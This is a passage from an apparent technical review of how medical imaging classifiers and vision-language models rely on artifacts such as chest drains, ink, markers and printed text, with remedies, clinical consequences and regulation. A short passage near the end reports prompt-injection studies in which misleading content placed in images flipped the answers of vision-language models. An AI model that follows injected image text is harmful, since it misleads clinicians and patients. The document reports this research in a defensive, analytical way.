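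A program that only checked for a tube would reach an AUC of (1 + 0.749 − 0.127)/2 = 0.81 on the one-sided cases, by the formula for a yes-or-no cue. That is higher than Algorithm 1's AUC and not far below Algorithm 2's. An overall AUC from a hospital like this one is therefore poor evidence that a network can detect air.

### The reversed subgroup

The hardest test compares patients who have a pneumothorax but no tube with controls who have a tube but no pneumothorax. A network that relies on tubes will wrongly score the controls higher. On a ward, the first group are patients with a new, untreated pneumothorax, and the controls are patients whose tube has already cleared the pneumothorax or was placed for another reason.

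In this subgroup, where only the patients without a pneumothorax had tubes, Algorithm 1 could not distinguish them from patients with a pneumothorax of any size. Algorithm 2 did significantly better, at least for pneumothoraces over 1 cm. When only the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes, the AUC rose to as much as 0.856 for Algorithm 1 and 0.974 for Algorithm 2.

Such a failure barely affects the overall AUC. Only 25.1% of the one-sided cases lacked a tube and 12.7% of the controls had one, so pairs where the ill patient has no tube and the control has one make up about 3% of all pairs. In about 65% of pairs, the ill patient has a tube and the control doesn't, so relying on tubes gives the right answer.

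Some controls with tubes in the subgroup may have had a little air left that nobody could see on the film. Rueckel and colleagues acknowledge this possible flaw, but they think an algorithm probably couldn't detect the air either.

### How much of the gain came from the outlines?

The outlines may not account for the whole improvement, because the training data changed at the same time. Algorithm 2 was trained on data from many clinics instead of one public collection. Its training data also included no pneumothorax cases that software had identified from written reports, so it probably had fewer wrong labels.

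About 3.4% of Algorithm 2's training images, roughly 2,500, came from the same hospital as the test images. They included patients with and without a pneumothorax, and both groups contained patients with and without tubes. The training data therefore included counterexamples to the drain shortcut, which is a mild form of rebalancing. Rueckel and colleagues consider the share too small to have biased the results much. That may be right for overall accuracy, but Müller and Berens' results suggest that a few counterexamples can have a large effect if training gives them enough weight.

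Algorithm 1 is a reason for caution. It had nearly the same design and already had outlines for almost half its pneumothorax cases, yet it was the one that failed on the reversed subgroup. According to the paper's summary, established algorithms trained without any outlines reached AUCs of up to 0.778, above Algorithm 1's 0.726. Partial outlining evidently wasn't enough. Isolating the effect of the outlines would require training one design twice on the same images, with and without them.

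The remedy also worked least well for small pneumothoraces. For gaps under 1 cm, Algorithm 2 still did better when a tube was present. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that small cases were underrepresented in training because only those large enough to trace could be used. They also propose that outlining the disease would protect against unnoticed artifacts, which would be its greatest advantage over other remedies. This is plausible, but tubes were the only artifact they tested.

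### Penalizing use of the artifact

One remedy is to mark the artifact and penalize the network for using it. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) does this by changing the training loss to *L* = *L*_CE + *λ*‖∇ₓ*L*_CE ∘ *M*‖². The gradient ∇ₓ*L*_CE measures how much the classification loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The mask *M* is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, so the extra term grows when small changes to the artifact would affect this loss.

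Rieger and colleagues proposed an alternative, CDEP, in 2020. It splits the image into the artifact and everything else and calculates an importance score *β* for each part. The penalty is *e*^*β*(artifact) / (*e*^*β*(artifact) + *e*^*β*(rest)). It equals 0.5 when the two parts matter equally and approaches 0 as the artifact's importance falls further below that of the rest.

Both methods need a mask for every affected image, which is a lot of work in a collection of 25,000. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, automated most of it in a repeating cycle:

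1. **Find a suspicious pattern.** Software groups images whose heat maps are unusual, or shows a person the image regions that matter most to individual units inside the network. The person decides whether the pattern is an artifact.
2. **Describe the artifact as a direction.** A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal features *a* for images with and without the artifact. Its weights give a direction *h* in feature space that points toward one group and away from the other.
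3. **Locate it.** Multiplying *a* and *h* element by element and tracing the result back to the pixels produces a heat map of the artifact, which a threshold turns into a mask.
4. **Correct the network.** The developer briefly retrains the final layers with a penalty such as RRR or CDEP, or uses the direction *h* to change the features.
5. **Test again.** The software cuts artifacts out of some images, pastes them into test images of every class, and measures accuracy. It also measures relevance, meaning the share of the heat map that falls on the artifact.

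The table gives results for RRR with VGG-16. The skin images come from ISIC 2019. The "L" marker appears in a collection of 12,611 hand radiographs, where the task was to place a child in one of five age bands.

| Artifact | Relevance on the artifact | Accuracy with artifacts pasted in | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marker | 18.4% → 13.1% | 71.8% → 72.2% | 80.1% → 80.0% |
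| Band-aid | 45.5% → 14.3% | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| Ruler, corrected after the other two | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% | 80.1% → 79.9% |
| "L" marker | 29.6% → 9.6% | 62.2% → 65.7% | 78.6% → 78.5% |

For three of the four artifacts, relevance fell by about two-thirds but accuracy recovered by only about three percentage points. For the skin marker, neither changed much. Full recovery may be impossible in this test, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion. Even so, the improvement looks much larger when measured by the heat maps than by the diagnoses. CDEP did less harm to accuracy on the original images. For band-aids, it left accuracy on those images at 80.2% but raised accuracy on the altered images only to 72.3%.

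The network could estimate a child's age from the size of the metal "L" marker. The collection scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand. This shortcut would give wrong answers at a hospital that used larger letters. Grouping the heat maps didn't reveal the shortcut, and the researchers found it only by inspecting individual units.

### Changing the features

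Developers can also use the direction *h* without a mask. In one version of ClArC, the developer retrains the network while adding *h* to the features of every image. Because every image now seems to contain the artifact, its presence no longer predicts anything. In another version, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the artifact from the features each time the network runs: *a*′ = *a* − *λh*, with *λ* chosen so that the features match those of an average artifact-free image along *h*.

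The method that most reduces an artifact's relevance doesn't always most improve accuracy when the artifact is present. For the "L" marker in ResNet-18, RRR reduced relevance from 23.3% to 16.4%, while the retrained version of ClArC reduced it only to 21.4%. But accuracy with markers pasted in rose from 66.6% to 74.4% with ClArC and only to 68.9% with RRR. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching an answer rather than penalizing attention to the artifact. Accuracy is the better guide here because it measures the output when the artifact is present.

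The ranking of methods differs between networks, too. In EfficientNet-B0, the same version of ClArC lowered accuracy on hands with pasted markers from 73.6% to 72.9%. The researchers also printed a text label on 10% of the melanoma images to create an artificial shortcut. With the text on every test image, RRR raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 35.6% to 75.7%, but VGG-16's only from 19.1% to 32.4%. The researchers think retraining only the last layers of VGG-16 couldn't undo such a strong shortcut.

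*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the cycle by using *h* to find more examples of the artifact. The software gives each image the score *s* = *h*ᵀ*a*, which is high when the features point in the artifact's direction. A person checks the highest-scoring images without an artifact label, corrects the labels, and recalculates *h*. A few rounds can turn a handful of examples into a labeled collection, which could also supply the labels that rebalancing needs.

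For pacemakers in CheXpert, this score separated images with and without the device with an AUC of 0.98 in a late layer of VGG16, compared with 0.70 in an early layer. In a vision transformer, it reached 0.86. The method could also locate the pacemaker. But the published corrections cover only artifacts that the researchers added themselves, so it isn't known whether the method can stop a network from relying on pacemakers.

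The paper recommends different directions for finding an artifact and for removing it. A linear classifier's weights are fitted to best separate images with the artifact from images without it, and they also compensate for unrelated variation in the features. These weights are good for finding images with the artifact but may not match the way it shifts the features. For removal, the paper recommends a direction calculated from the covariance between the features and the artifact labels.

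### When the artifact lies on the disease

Most of these remedies become less safe when the artifact overlaps the evidence. If ink crosses a mole, an RRR mask over the ink also penalizes the network for using the pigment between and beneath the strokes. MaskMedPaint has the reverse problem, because its lesion mask also protects any part of a ruler lying across the lesion. Jin and colleagues warn that MaskMedPaint may fail in such cases.

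Outlining the disease in training images doesn't fully prevent reliance on chest drains. A drain often runs through the space where the air collects, so an accurate outline of a pneumothorax can contain part of the drain. A network trained on such outlines could still learn to use the drain to locate the pneumothorax. This may be one reason Algorithm 2 kept some of its bias, though Rueckel and colleagues didn't examine this possibility.

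A network may also use the same features to detect an artifact and a disease, even when the two are far apart in the image. Removing the artifact's influence then weakens the network's response to the disease, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* calls collateral damage. Its example is melanoma, where features for suspicious color patterns may also respond to natural differences in skin tone.

How much accuracy is lost on clean images, those without the artifact, depends on which images the developer edits. In ResNet50, subtracting the artifact from every image left accuracy on clean images at 0.83 for endoscopy, where the artifact was a printed time stamp, and 0.72 for radiographs, where it was added brightness. When the software edited only images that met a condition, such as seeming to contain the artifact, those accuracies were 0.97 and 0.81. Selective editing is therefore better for patients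 without the artifact. It helps less when a patient has both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, because the software will still edit that patient's features.

Editing also can't supply signs of disease that the network never learned. A ResNet50 trained on melanoma images with an added black circle classified 87% of clean images correctly, but only 28% when every image had the circle. Selective editing raised accuracy on images with the circle to 60%. Retraining the network with a penalty on the artifact's direction brought it close to the accuracy on clean images, probably because retraining let the network learn other signs of disease.

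## Do pretrained and vision-language models rely on the same artifacts?

Most of the classifiers above learned one task from images with diagnostic labels. Many newer systems start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large image collection, often with the radiologists' reports alongside. Developers can freeze this model and train a small classifier on its features, or retrain the whole network on labeled images (fine-tuning). They can also compare an image with a written description of each disease without any further training (zero-shot classification). Some vision-language models also answer written questions, using a language model that takes the image's features and the question as input.

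Pretrained and vision-language models can encode the same drains and markers as ordinary classifiers, but there is less evidence about whether their answers depend on these features. They also have a weakness of their own, because they can read words in an image and treat them as information.

### What a report could teach

Models usually learn from reports by contrastive training, the method used by CLIP. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, another turns each report into one, and training makes the lists for an image and its own report more similar. In a batch of 32 pairs, the loss for image *i* is −log(*e*^*s*ᵢᵢ / Σⱼ *e*^*s*ᵢⱼ), leaving out a scaling factor, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and report *j*. The loss is small only when the image matches its own report much better than the other 31.

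Any visible feature that helps pick out the right report therefore reduces the loss. Suppose one report describes a chest tube without a pneumothorax, and another describes a large pneumothorax without a chest tube. To match both reports to their images, the network has to represent the tube and the pneumothorax separately. Training on a bare "pneumothorax" label encourages this separation much less. But if nearly every report that mentions a chest tube also mentions a pneumothorax, one feature can represent both, and training on the text may link the two more closely.

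The network may learn to use a hospital's tag even though reports rarely mention it. If two hospitals phrase their reports differently, recognizing the hospital from its tag helps the network match an image to the right report.

### The watermark experiment of 2022

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) tested whether training on reports makes a network less dependent on marks printed on the images. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 228,000 chest radiographs with reports, and gave each of five findings, such as pleural effusion, its own symbol. They then stamped symbols on a random 90% of the training images. About 81% of the training images carried the symbols of the findings the patient had, 9% carried the symbols of the findings the patient didn't have, and 10% had no symbols.

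They then trained two ResNet-50 networks, one on the five labels and the other by matching images to reports. They fine-tuned both on about 2,200 unstamped radiographs from CheXpert and tested them on 234 others. The table gives the mean AUC over the five findings.

| Training on stamped images | No symbols | Symbol on diseased images | Symbol on healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
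| Labels, then clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Reports, then clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

When the symbols were on healthy images, the fine-tuned network that had learned from reports scored 0.648, while the one that had learned from labels ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Palepu and Beam conclude that learning from reports reduces reliance on shortcuts but does not eliminate it.

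The zero-shot result is evidence against the researchers' hypothesis that the network might ignore visual features with no counterpart in the text. They added the symbols long after radiologists had written the reports, so the reports could not mention them. Yet the network still ranked more than 80% of pairs wrongly when the symbols were misleading. The symbols helped match images to reports because they went with the findings that the reports described.

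Most of the benefit therefore appeared during fine-tuning, and some of it may come from a difference in procedure. The network trained on labels kept its old output layer, which was already tuned to the symbols, and clean images contain nothing to correct that. The network trained on reports received a new output layer that had never been trained on a symbol. Training on reports also seems to have lowered performance on ordinary images. Among networks trained without symbols, the one trained on reports reached 0.812 on these images after fine-tuning, compared with 0.867 for the one trained on labels, although the paper's text describes them as comparable.

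Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Classification* that training on image-text pairs steers a network's attention toward lesions better than ordinary classification does. But their texts were prompts made from class labels, so the result is weak evidence about training on reports that mention drains.

### Real artifacts in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues looked for real artifacts in MedCLIP, which was trained on four collections of chest images. During training, MedCLIP uses a standard medical vocabulary to estimate how closely an image's findings match a text, so images don't need their own reports.

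The researchers froze MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 probes: one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes on three tasks:

- **Pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14**, comparing patients with and without drains.
- **Enlarged hearts in PadChest**, comparing X-ray machines made by Philips and by Imaging Dynamics.
- **Pneumothorax in PadChest**, comparing the same two makes of machine.

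They wanted to know whether real artifacts follow the pattern that Boland and colleagues found with planted artifacts, where noise affected early layers and squares affected later layers. As before, they measured confidence as a score's distance from 0.5.

For chest drains, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a localized shortcut. The support is weak, though, because confidence also rose late for pneumothorax patients without drains. Signs of the disease itself may only become detectable at that depth. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher when a drain was present, but confidence is measured as the score's distance from 0.5, so it doesn't show whether the drain pushed the score toward disease or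 away from it.

The final probe's similar AUCs with and without drains don't settle the question either, and the probe was overconfident in both groups.

The PadChest results are more suggestive. In the training images, pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on Philips machines (0.64%) as on Imaging Dynamics machines (0.08%), while enlarged hearts were about equally common on both. Information about the machine could therefore help the probes much only in the pneumothorax task. There, the probes' confidence jumped as early as block 3, as it had with planted noise, while in the heart task the curves for the two machines stayed close together.

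The AUCs for pneumothorax in PadChest support the same conclusion. The probe's AUC was 0.801 for Philips images, 0.852 for Imaging Dynamics images and 0.875 for both together. The combined AUC is the highest because, as with Zech and colleagues' pooled hospitals, the probe ranked pairs of patients imaged on different machines more accurately than pairs imaged on the same machine. Given the group sizes, its AUC for pairs from different machines must have been about 0.945.

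The cue could be the machine's noise or contrast, or the kind of patient each machine was used for. It could also be localized, because the Imaging Dynamics images have an "R" marker in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't tell from their curves which it is. The test set had only 82 patients with pneumothorax, four of them imaged on Imaging Dynamics machines, so all these figures are rough.

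Even a clear result would mainly be about the probes. MedCLIP was frozen, so it was the probes that learned from the new datasets to associate a drain or a machine with pneumothorax. The study can show what information a new classifier can get from MedCLIP's features, but the researchers didn't edit any images. They also cite earlier work in which six CLIP-type models, including MedCLIP, did better zero-shot on radiographs with drains. That work involved no new classifier, so the gap must come from pretraining or from cases without drains being harder.

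### A drain that the model reports but does not use

A model can recognize a drain without using it to diagnose pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about radiographs from NIH-CXR14. The pneumothorax question covered 864 images, half of which showed the condition, and Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" every time. When Qwen2.5-VL was checked on 150 of the images with pneumothorax, however, it reported a drain in 52.7%. Since it gave the same answer about pneumothorax for every image, that answer couldn't have depended on the drain.

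The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal features. The probes detected drains with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.98. The table shows how well they detected pneumothorax. The last column gives results on a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined the pneumothorax.

| Model | Pneumothorax cases the model found | Probe AUC, all cases | Probe AUC, cases without drains | Probe AUC, outlined cases |
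|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

The probes' AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.20 when only undrained cases counted as pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa take this as a sign that the probes partly relied on the drain, though undrained cases may also be harder, and there were only 92 of them, identified by a model. Removing the direction that represented drains from the features changed the AUC by at most 0.067. This suggests a smaller role for drains, unless the features also represent them in ways that one direction doesn't capture.

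Kale and Bajwa treat the SIIM-ACR result as decisive because an outline of air can't be left over from a treated pneumothorax. This removes doubts about the labels, but a patient can have both air and a drain, so the probes could still have relied on drains. The probe results also don't show whether MedGemma and Lingshu, which do detect many cases, rely on drains when they answer "yes". Testing that would require adding or removing the drain.

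### Marks in medical exam questions

*MedQA-MM* includes such a test for arrows and similar marks. The paper audits 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical question sets, many of which come from teaching material and journals. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 models to screen the 13,940 images and found:

- visible text in 5,645 images
- arrows, circles, boxes or other added marks in 4,970
- visible context, such as a patient's apparent age or surroundings, in 2,642
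- devices or treatment materials in 955

To measure reliance on artifacts, the researchers looked for marks that pointed to the answer but weren't needed to understand the question. They used software to erase the marks, discarded edits that damaged the image, and kept 200 pairs of original and edited images. Sixteen model configurations then answered each version ten times.

Erasing the marks lowered average accuracy by 1.82 percentage points for the Qwen3.5 models, 1.18 for the GPT-5.4 models and 0.83 for the Qwen3-VL models, but raised it by 0.23 for the MedGemma models. The largest drop among individually reported models was 3.75 points, equivalent to seven or eight of the 200 questions. GPT-5.4 itself lost only 0.05 points, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55.

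Models often mentioned a mark without depending on it. Of the MedGemma-27B replies that mentioned a mark, only 1.7% were correct with it and wrong once it was removed, compared with 16.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. A model's written explanation, like a heat map, is therefore weak evidence that it relied on a mark.

The audit has no such test for devices or printed text. The researchers examined 1,347 candidate questions with devices and confirmed only 9 in which the device revealed the answer. They prefer to exclude these questions because erasing a tube or an implant can change the medical content. Visible text revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65 questions, but only 15 of those images could be edited safely.

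The wording of the questions had larger effects. When the researchers lengthened wrong options so that the correct one no longer stood out as the longest, accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Thirteen open-model configurations averaged 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it. On the paper's own set of 1,000 filtered questions, accuracy without the image fell to 5.21%, far below guessing, probably because the filtering favored questions that models got wrong without the image.

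### When the model hardly uses the image

A model that barely uses an image can't rely much on artifacts in it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) tested whether models use the image with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical model that received only the question text scored 55.3%, more than two systems that also received the radiograph. Four other systems did use the image but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped it for a radiograph with the opposite label. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena et al., 2026) likewise found that text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence, and that irrelevant reports heavily influenced those decisions.

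If erasing an arrow or a drain barely changes a model's output, the model may be using the anatomy well or mostly not using the image. An auditor can distinguish the two by also swapping in a radiograph with the opposite diagnosis and checking whether the output changes.

### Arrows and words that mislead

Misleading marks can have much larger effects than the helpful ones in exam questions. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave ten vision-language models 240 chest radiographs and asked them to choose one of 12 findings, then repeated the question with an arrow pointing away from the real finding. On average, 61.7% of previously correct answers became wrong. The arrows seem to have disrupted the answers more than they steered them toward the suggested finding, since only 16.5% of the new errors matched that finding, compared with about 9% if errors were spread evenly over the 11 wrong choices.

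The models were also poor at the task on plain images, where their accuracy ranged from 8.3% (chance) to 35.8%. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky, and almost any change to the image could have flipped those. Arrows on the correct spot didn't improve accuracy, which averaged about 22% with them and 24% on plain images, though the two averages cover somewhat different cases.

Misleading text in the prompt turned between 45.6% and 78.1% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the text's source. About three-quarters of those errors matched the finding that the text suggested.

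Words printed in the image might have a similar effect. An ordinary classifier processes a printed word only as a pattern of pixels, and usually responds to it because that pattern appeared with a diagnosis in training. A vision-language model can read "malignant" on an image and follow it even if its training data didn't link the printed word to a diagnosis. In a 2025 study of tissue slides, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found that text in the image could worsen vision-language models' judgments, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research center that co-led the work. The models, all from 2024, followed false labels and watermarks placed beside the tissue.

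Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), misleading content inserted into surgical images reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 0.65 to 0.24. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that images can be used to manipulate a system unless it treats the text in them as untrusted.

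These tests use false or hostile content, which is a harsher challenge than the true, routine text on most radiographs. They show that inserted content can change a model's answer, but they don't measure how much a technologist's correct "portable" label would raise its estimate of pneumonia.

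## What are the consequences for patients and for deployment?

A wrong score harms a patient only by affecting decisions about their care. Depending on the setting, an artifact that misleads a classifier can delay treatment, lead to surgery, or make little difference.

### An untreated pneumothorax in the queue

Triage software moves urgent images to the top of a radiologist's worklist. If it misses a pneumothorax, a radiologist will normally still read the image, but later. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* describes a hospital where reporting took 100 minutes with automatic pneumothorax alerts and 186 minutes without them. A patient whose pneumothorax isn't flagged doesn't get the faster report, and may wait longer than they would have without the software because flagged patients move ahead of them.

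Reliance on drains concentrates these delays on untreated patients. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain and 50% in patients without one. The developer tests it at a hospital where 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, and reports a sensitivity of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If a walk-in clinic where only 5% of pneumothorax patients have a drain then installs it, sensitivity falls to 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 50% = 52%. The classifier misses 48 of every 100 pneumothorax patients at the clinic instead of the expected 18, and almost all of the 48 are untreated.

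The same pattern appears in real data. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a widely copied chest X-ray network. It performed poorly when none of the pneumothorax cases had a chest tube, and notably better as the share of cases with a tube increased.

Small untreated pneumothoraces seem to be the hardest for models to detect. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features of frozen pretrained models and compared small pneumothoraces with and without a chest tube. Most models did well when a tube was present, but all of them did no better than guessing when it was absent. Both groups had small pneumothoraces, so size is a weaker explanation here than in the 2019 audit. The best conventionally trained network also outlined the air slightly better without a tube, with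 an overlap score of 0.308 compared with 0.248, where 1 is perfect. Both scores are poor, but they are not evidence that the untreated cases were harder to see. These were research models, not commercial products.

### Excisions after ink

Winkler and colleagues' paired photographs contained far more melanomas than a typical clinic sees. At a clinic where 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the sensitivity and specificity they measured would give these results:

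| | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Lesions flagged per melanoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 19 | 156 | About 9 |
| Ink on every lesion | 20 | 531 | About 28 |

If a dermatologist removed every flagged lesion, ink markings would cause about 375 unnecessary excisions, each leaving a scar and requiring a laboratory examination. The real number would be smaller, because few dermatologists would follow the software that closely and few clinics ink every lesion. But the lesions that doctors ink are often the doubtful ones, where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision.

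Colored patches can instead cause melanomas to be missed. In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, the patches made the network classify most melanomas as benign. A patient who is falsely reassured may not come back for months.

### New markers, same patients

A classifier that relies on a hospital's side markers can change its predictions when the hospital replaces them. Suppose the old marker on one ward adds 1 to the log odds of pneumonia, and the new marker adds nothing. A patient who would have scored 60% with the old marker now scores 36%. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier no longer flags patients who would have scored between 50% and 73%. A shift of 1 is modest compared with the shift of nearly 14 that DeGrave and colleagues produced by swapping the marker on one image.

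An AUC calculated for that ward might not show the problem. If every patient's log odds fall by the same amount, the patients' ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the number of alarms would fall. While old and new markers are both in use, the ranking would change too, because two equally ill patients could receive different scores.

### Could the same cue be harmless elsewhere?

Reliance on drains matters little, at least for missed diagnoses, when software drafts reports on inpatients who already have a drain. The staff know about the pneumothorax, a radiologist checks the draft, and the classifier in the example above finds 90% of these cases.

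Doctors order follow-up radiographs largely to find out whether the air has gone and the drain can come out. A classifier that reports pneumothorax because it detects a drain gives the wrong answer when the air has gone but the drain is still in. If 40 of 100 inpatients with drains still have air around the lung, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50% correctly reports 36 pneumothoraces, misses 4, and reports 30 that have resolved. That makes 34 of the 100 draft reports wrong. A radiologist who trusts them might leave a drain in longer than necessary or order another scan, and correcting them takes time.

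The cue does less harm when the question is about treatment. A classifier that relies on it could work quite well for a hospital that wants to find old images of treated pneumothorax for teaching, but it would undercount untreated cases if the hospital used it to count all its pneumothorax cases.

### A commercial product on patients without drains

The strongest evidence that not every product fails on untreated patients comes from Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested version 1.2 of Annalise CXR, a commercial system that checks chest radiographs for 124 findings, on 2,557 studies from an Australian radiology provider and the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Three thoracic radiologists labeled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images, reports and any CT reports.

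The researchers considered simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and other central structures toward the opposite side. They recalculated the AUC within each subgroup and treated a drop of more than 0.05 as clinically important.

| Patients included | Simple cases | AUC, simple | Tension cases | AUC, tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
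| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures or rib removal | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

When drained patients were excluded, the product's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.986 (95% CI 0.979 to 0.992). The network in the 2019 audit had scored 0.77 on undrained cases. The two test sets differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But a product that ranks untreated patients this well can't be depending on the drain to recognize pneumothorax.

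Seah and colleagues think the detailed training labels made the difference. Drains were among the 124 findings, so the network had to learn to tell a drain from a pneumothorax. They point out that posture was the only one of the four subgroup characteristics without a training label, and that patients who weren't upright had the largest drop. But they acknowledge that a pneumothorax is harder to see in those patients, which could explain the drop by itself.

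The study doesn't show that the product ignores drains. The researchers give no AUC for patients with drains, or for reversed pairs, in which the patient with pneumothorax has no drain and the patient without it has one. The published counts give 65 × 179 reversed pairs, about 3% of all pairs. The AUCs imply that the network ranked about 7,500 pairs wrongly, and that about 5,500 of these included at least one drained patient. If all 5,500 were reversed pairs, the AUC for reversed pairs would be only about 0.53. This is unlikely, but the figures don't rule it out.

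The test data also came from the same population as the training data. Nine of the 11 authors worked for Annalise.ai or were seconded to it, and the company supported the study. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who had labeled the drains in the 2019 audit, was one of the two who declared no interests.

### False alarms on treated patients

A later test of the same company's software suggests that drains still affect it, but in a different group of patients. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) used 985 radiographs from four hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network in the United States, 435 of them with a pneumothorax. For each positive case, they took the next negative one from the same X-ray machine, which largely prevents the machine from being a cue. Three of the 13 authors were affiliated with the company.

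Overall, the software had an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. On images with a drain, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 and specificity was below 50%, so the software flagged more than half of the patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. It also fell short in two small groups of images sorted by manufacturer, where it missed 3 of 9 cases. The other shortfalls Hillis and colleagues describe were on images showing a drain or another related finding, so the software apparently performed well on patients without drains.

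They suggest that the software may use the drain to identify pneumothorax, or may respond to signs of a resolved pneumothorax. The radiologists who set the correct answers saw only the radiograph, so they may also have missed some remaining air. In triage, the likely result is a queue with too many treated patients near the top, which is less dangerous than missing untreated ones. In follow-up, the same error produced the 30 wrong drafts in the example above.

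Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a different maker's product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID. All of them work at the University of Tokyo Hospital, which has used the software since 2023. They checked its results on radiographs of patients lying down against CT scans taken within six hours, which reveal air that a radiograph can miss. They counted each side of the chest separately.

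The software found 76 of 114 pneumothoraces. A chest tube was present in 34 of those it found and 16 of the 38 it missed, so its sensitivity was 68% with a tube and 66% without. The researchers conclude that tubes aren't a significant confounding factor. A gap as large as the invented example's 40 points looks very unlikely, but with groups this small, the results are compatible with sensitivity being up to about 20 points higher in patients with tubes.

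Differences in pneumothorax size could also have hidden some reliance on chest tubes. The software found almost all pneumothoraces wider than 35 mm but only 45% of the smaller ones. If treatment had already shrunk the drained pneumothoraces, they should have been harder to find, so equal sensitivity for drained and undrained cases could mean that the tube was helping the software. The researchers didn't compare cases of similar size or report how many of the 340 sides without a pneumothorax had a tube. They traced ten of the 19 false alarms to skin folds and two to external medical devices.

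Other tests of marketed products show large differences in performance but don't show whether drains explain them. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reports that the sensitivity of nine products ranged from 54.3% to 92.5% on the same 394 radiographs. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* reports a sensitivity of 60.4% and a specificity of 96.6% for GE Healthcare's software on portable machines. A hospital could not tell from these figures alone how many of the missed patients were untreated.

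### Errors on images and harm to patients

The studies of ink, drains and markers measured errors on stored or edited images. None of those described so far followed a patient who was harmed because an artifact misled a classifier. The delays and needless excisions above are inferences from those errors and from how clinics work.

The results that concern patient care are mostly favorable. AuntMinnie's *AI detects pneumothorax after lung needle biopsies* reports that 2% of patients with a pneumothorax later needed a drainage catheter when doctors used AI software, compared with 5% when they didn't. A pneumothorax after a biopsy is new and usually has no drain, so software that depended heavily on drains would probably have helped little. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, using the software raised residents' sensitivity from 46.8% to 57.3%. But the residents always judged each image without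 the software first, so the study couldn't show whether doctors would be less careful when the software fails to flag an abnormality.

The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety. When software fails to flag a pneumothorax, the patient's record may show only that the report came late. To connect the delay with the artifact, someone would have to compare the software's output with the final diagnosis and note whether a drain was visible.

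### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly expect subgroup results, but they don't generally ask for performance broken down by artifact. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups and addressing possible sources of bias. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health and tell users, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Patients with a drain could count as such a group, but the Act doesn't name drains, ink or image markers.

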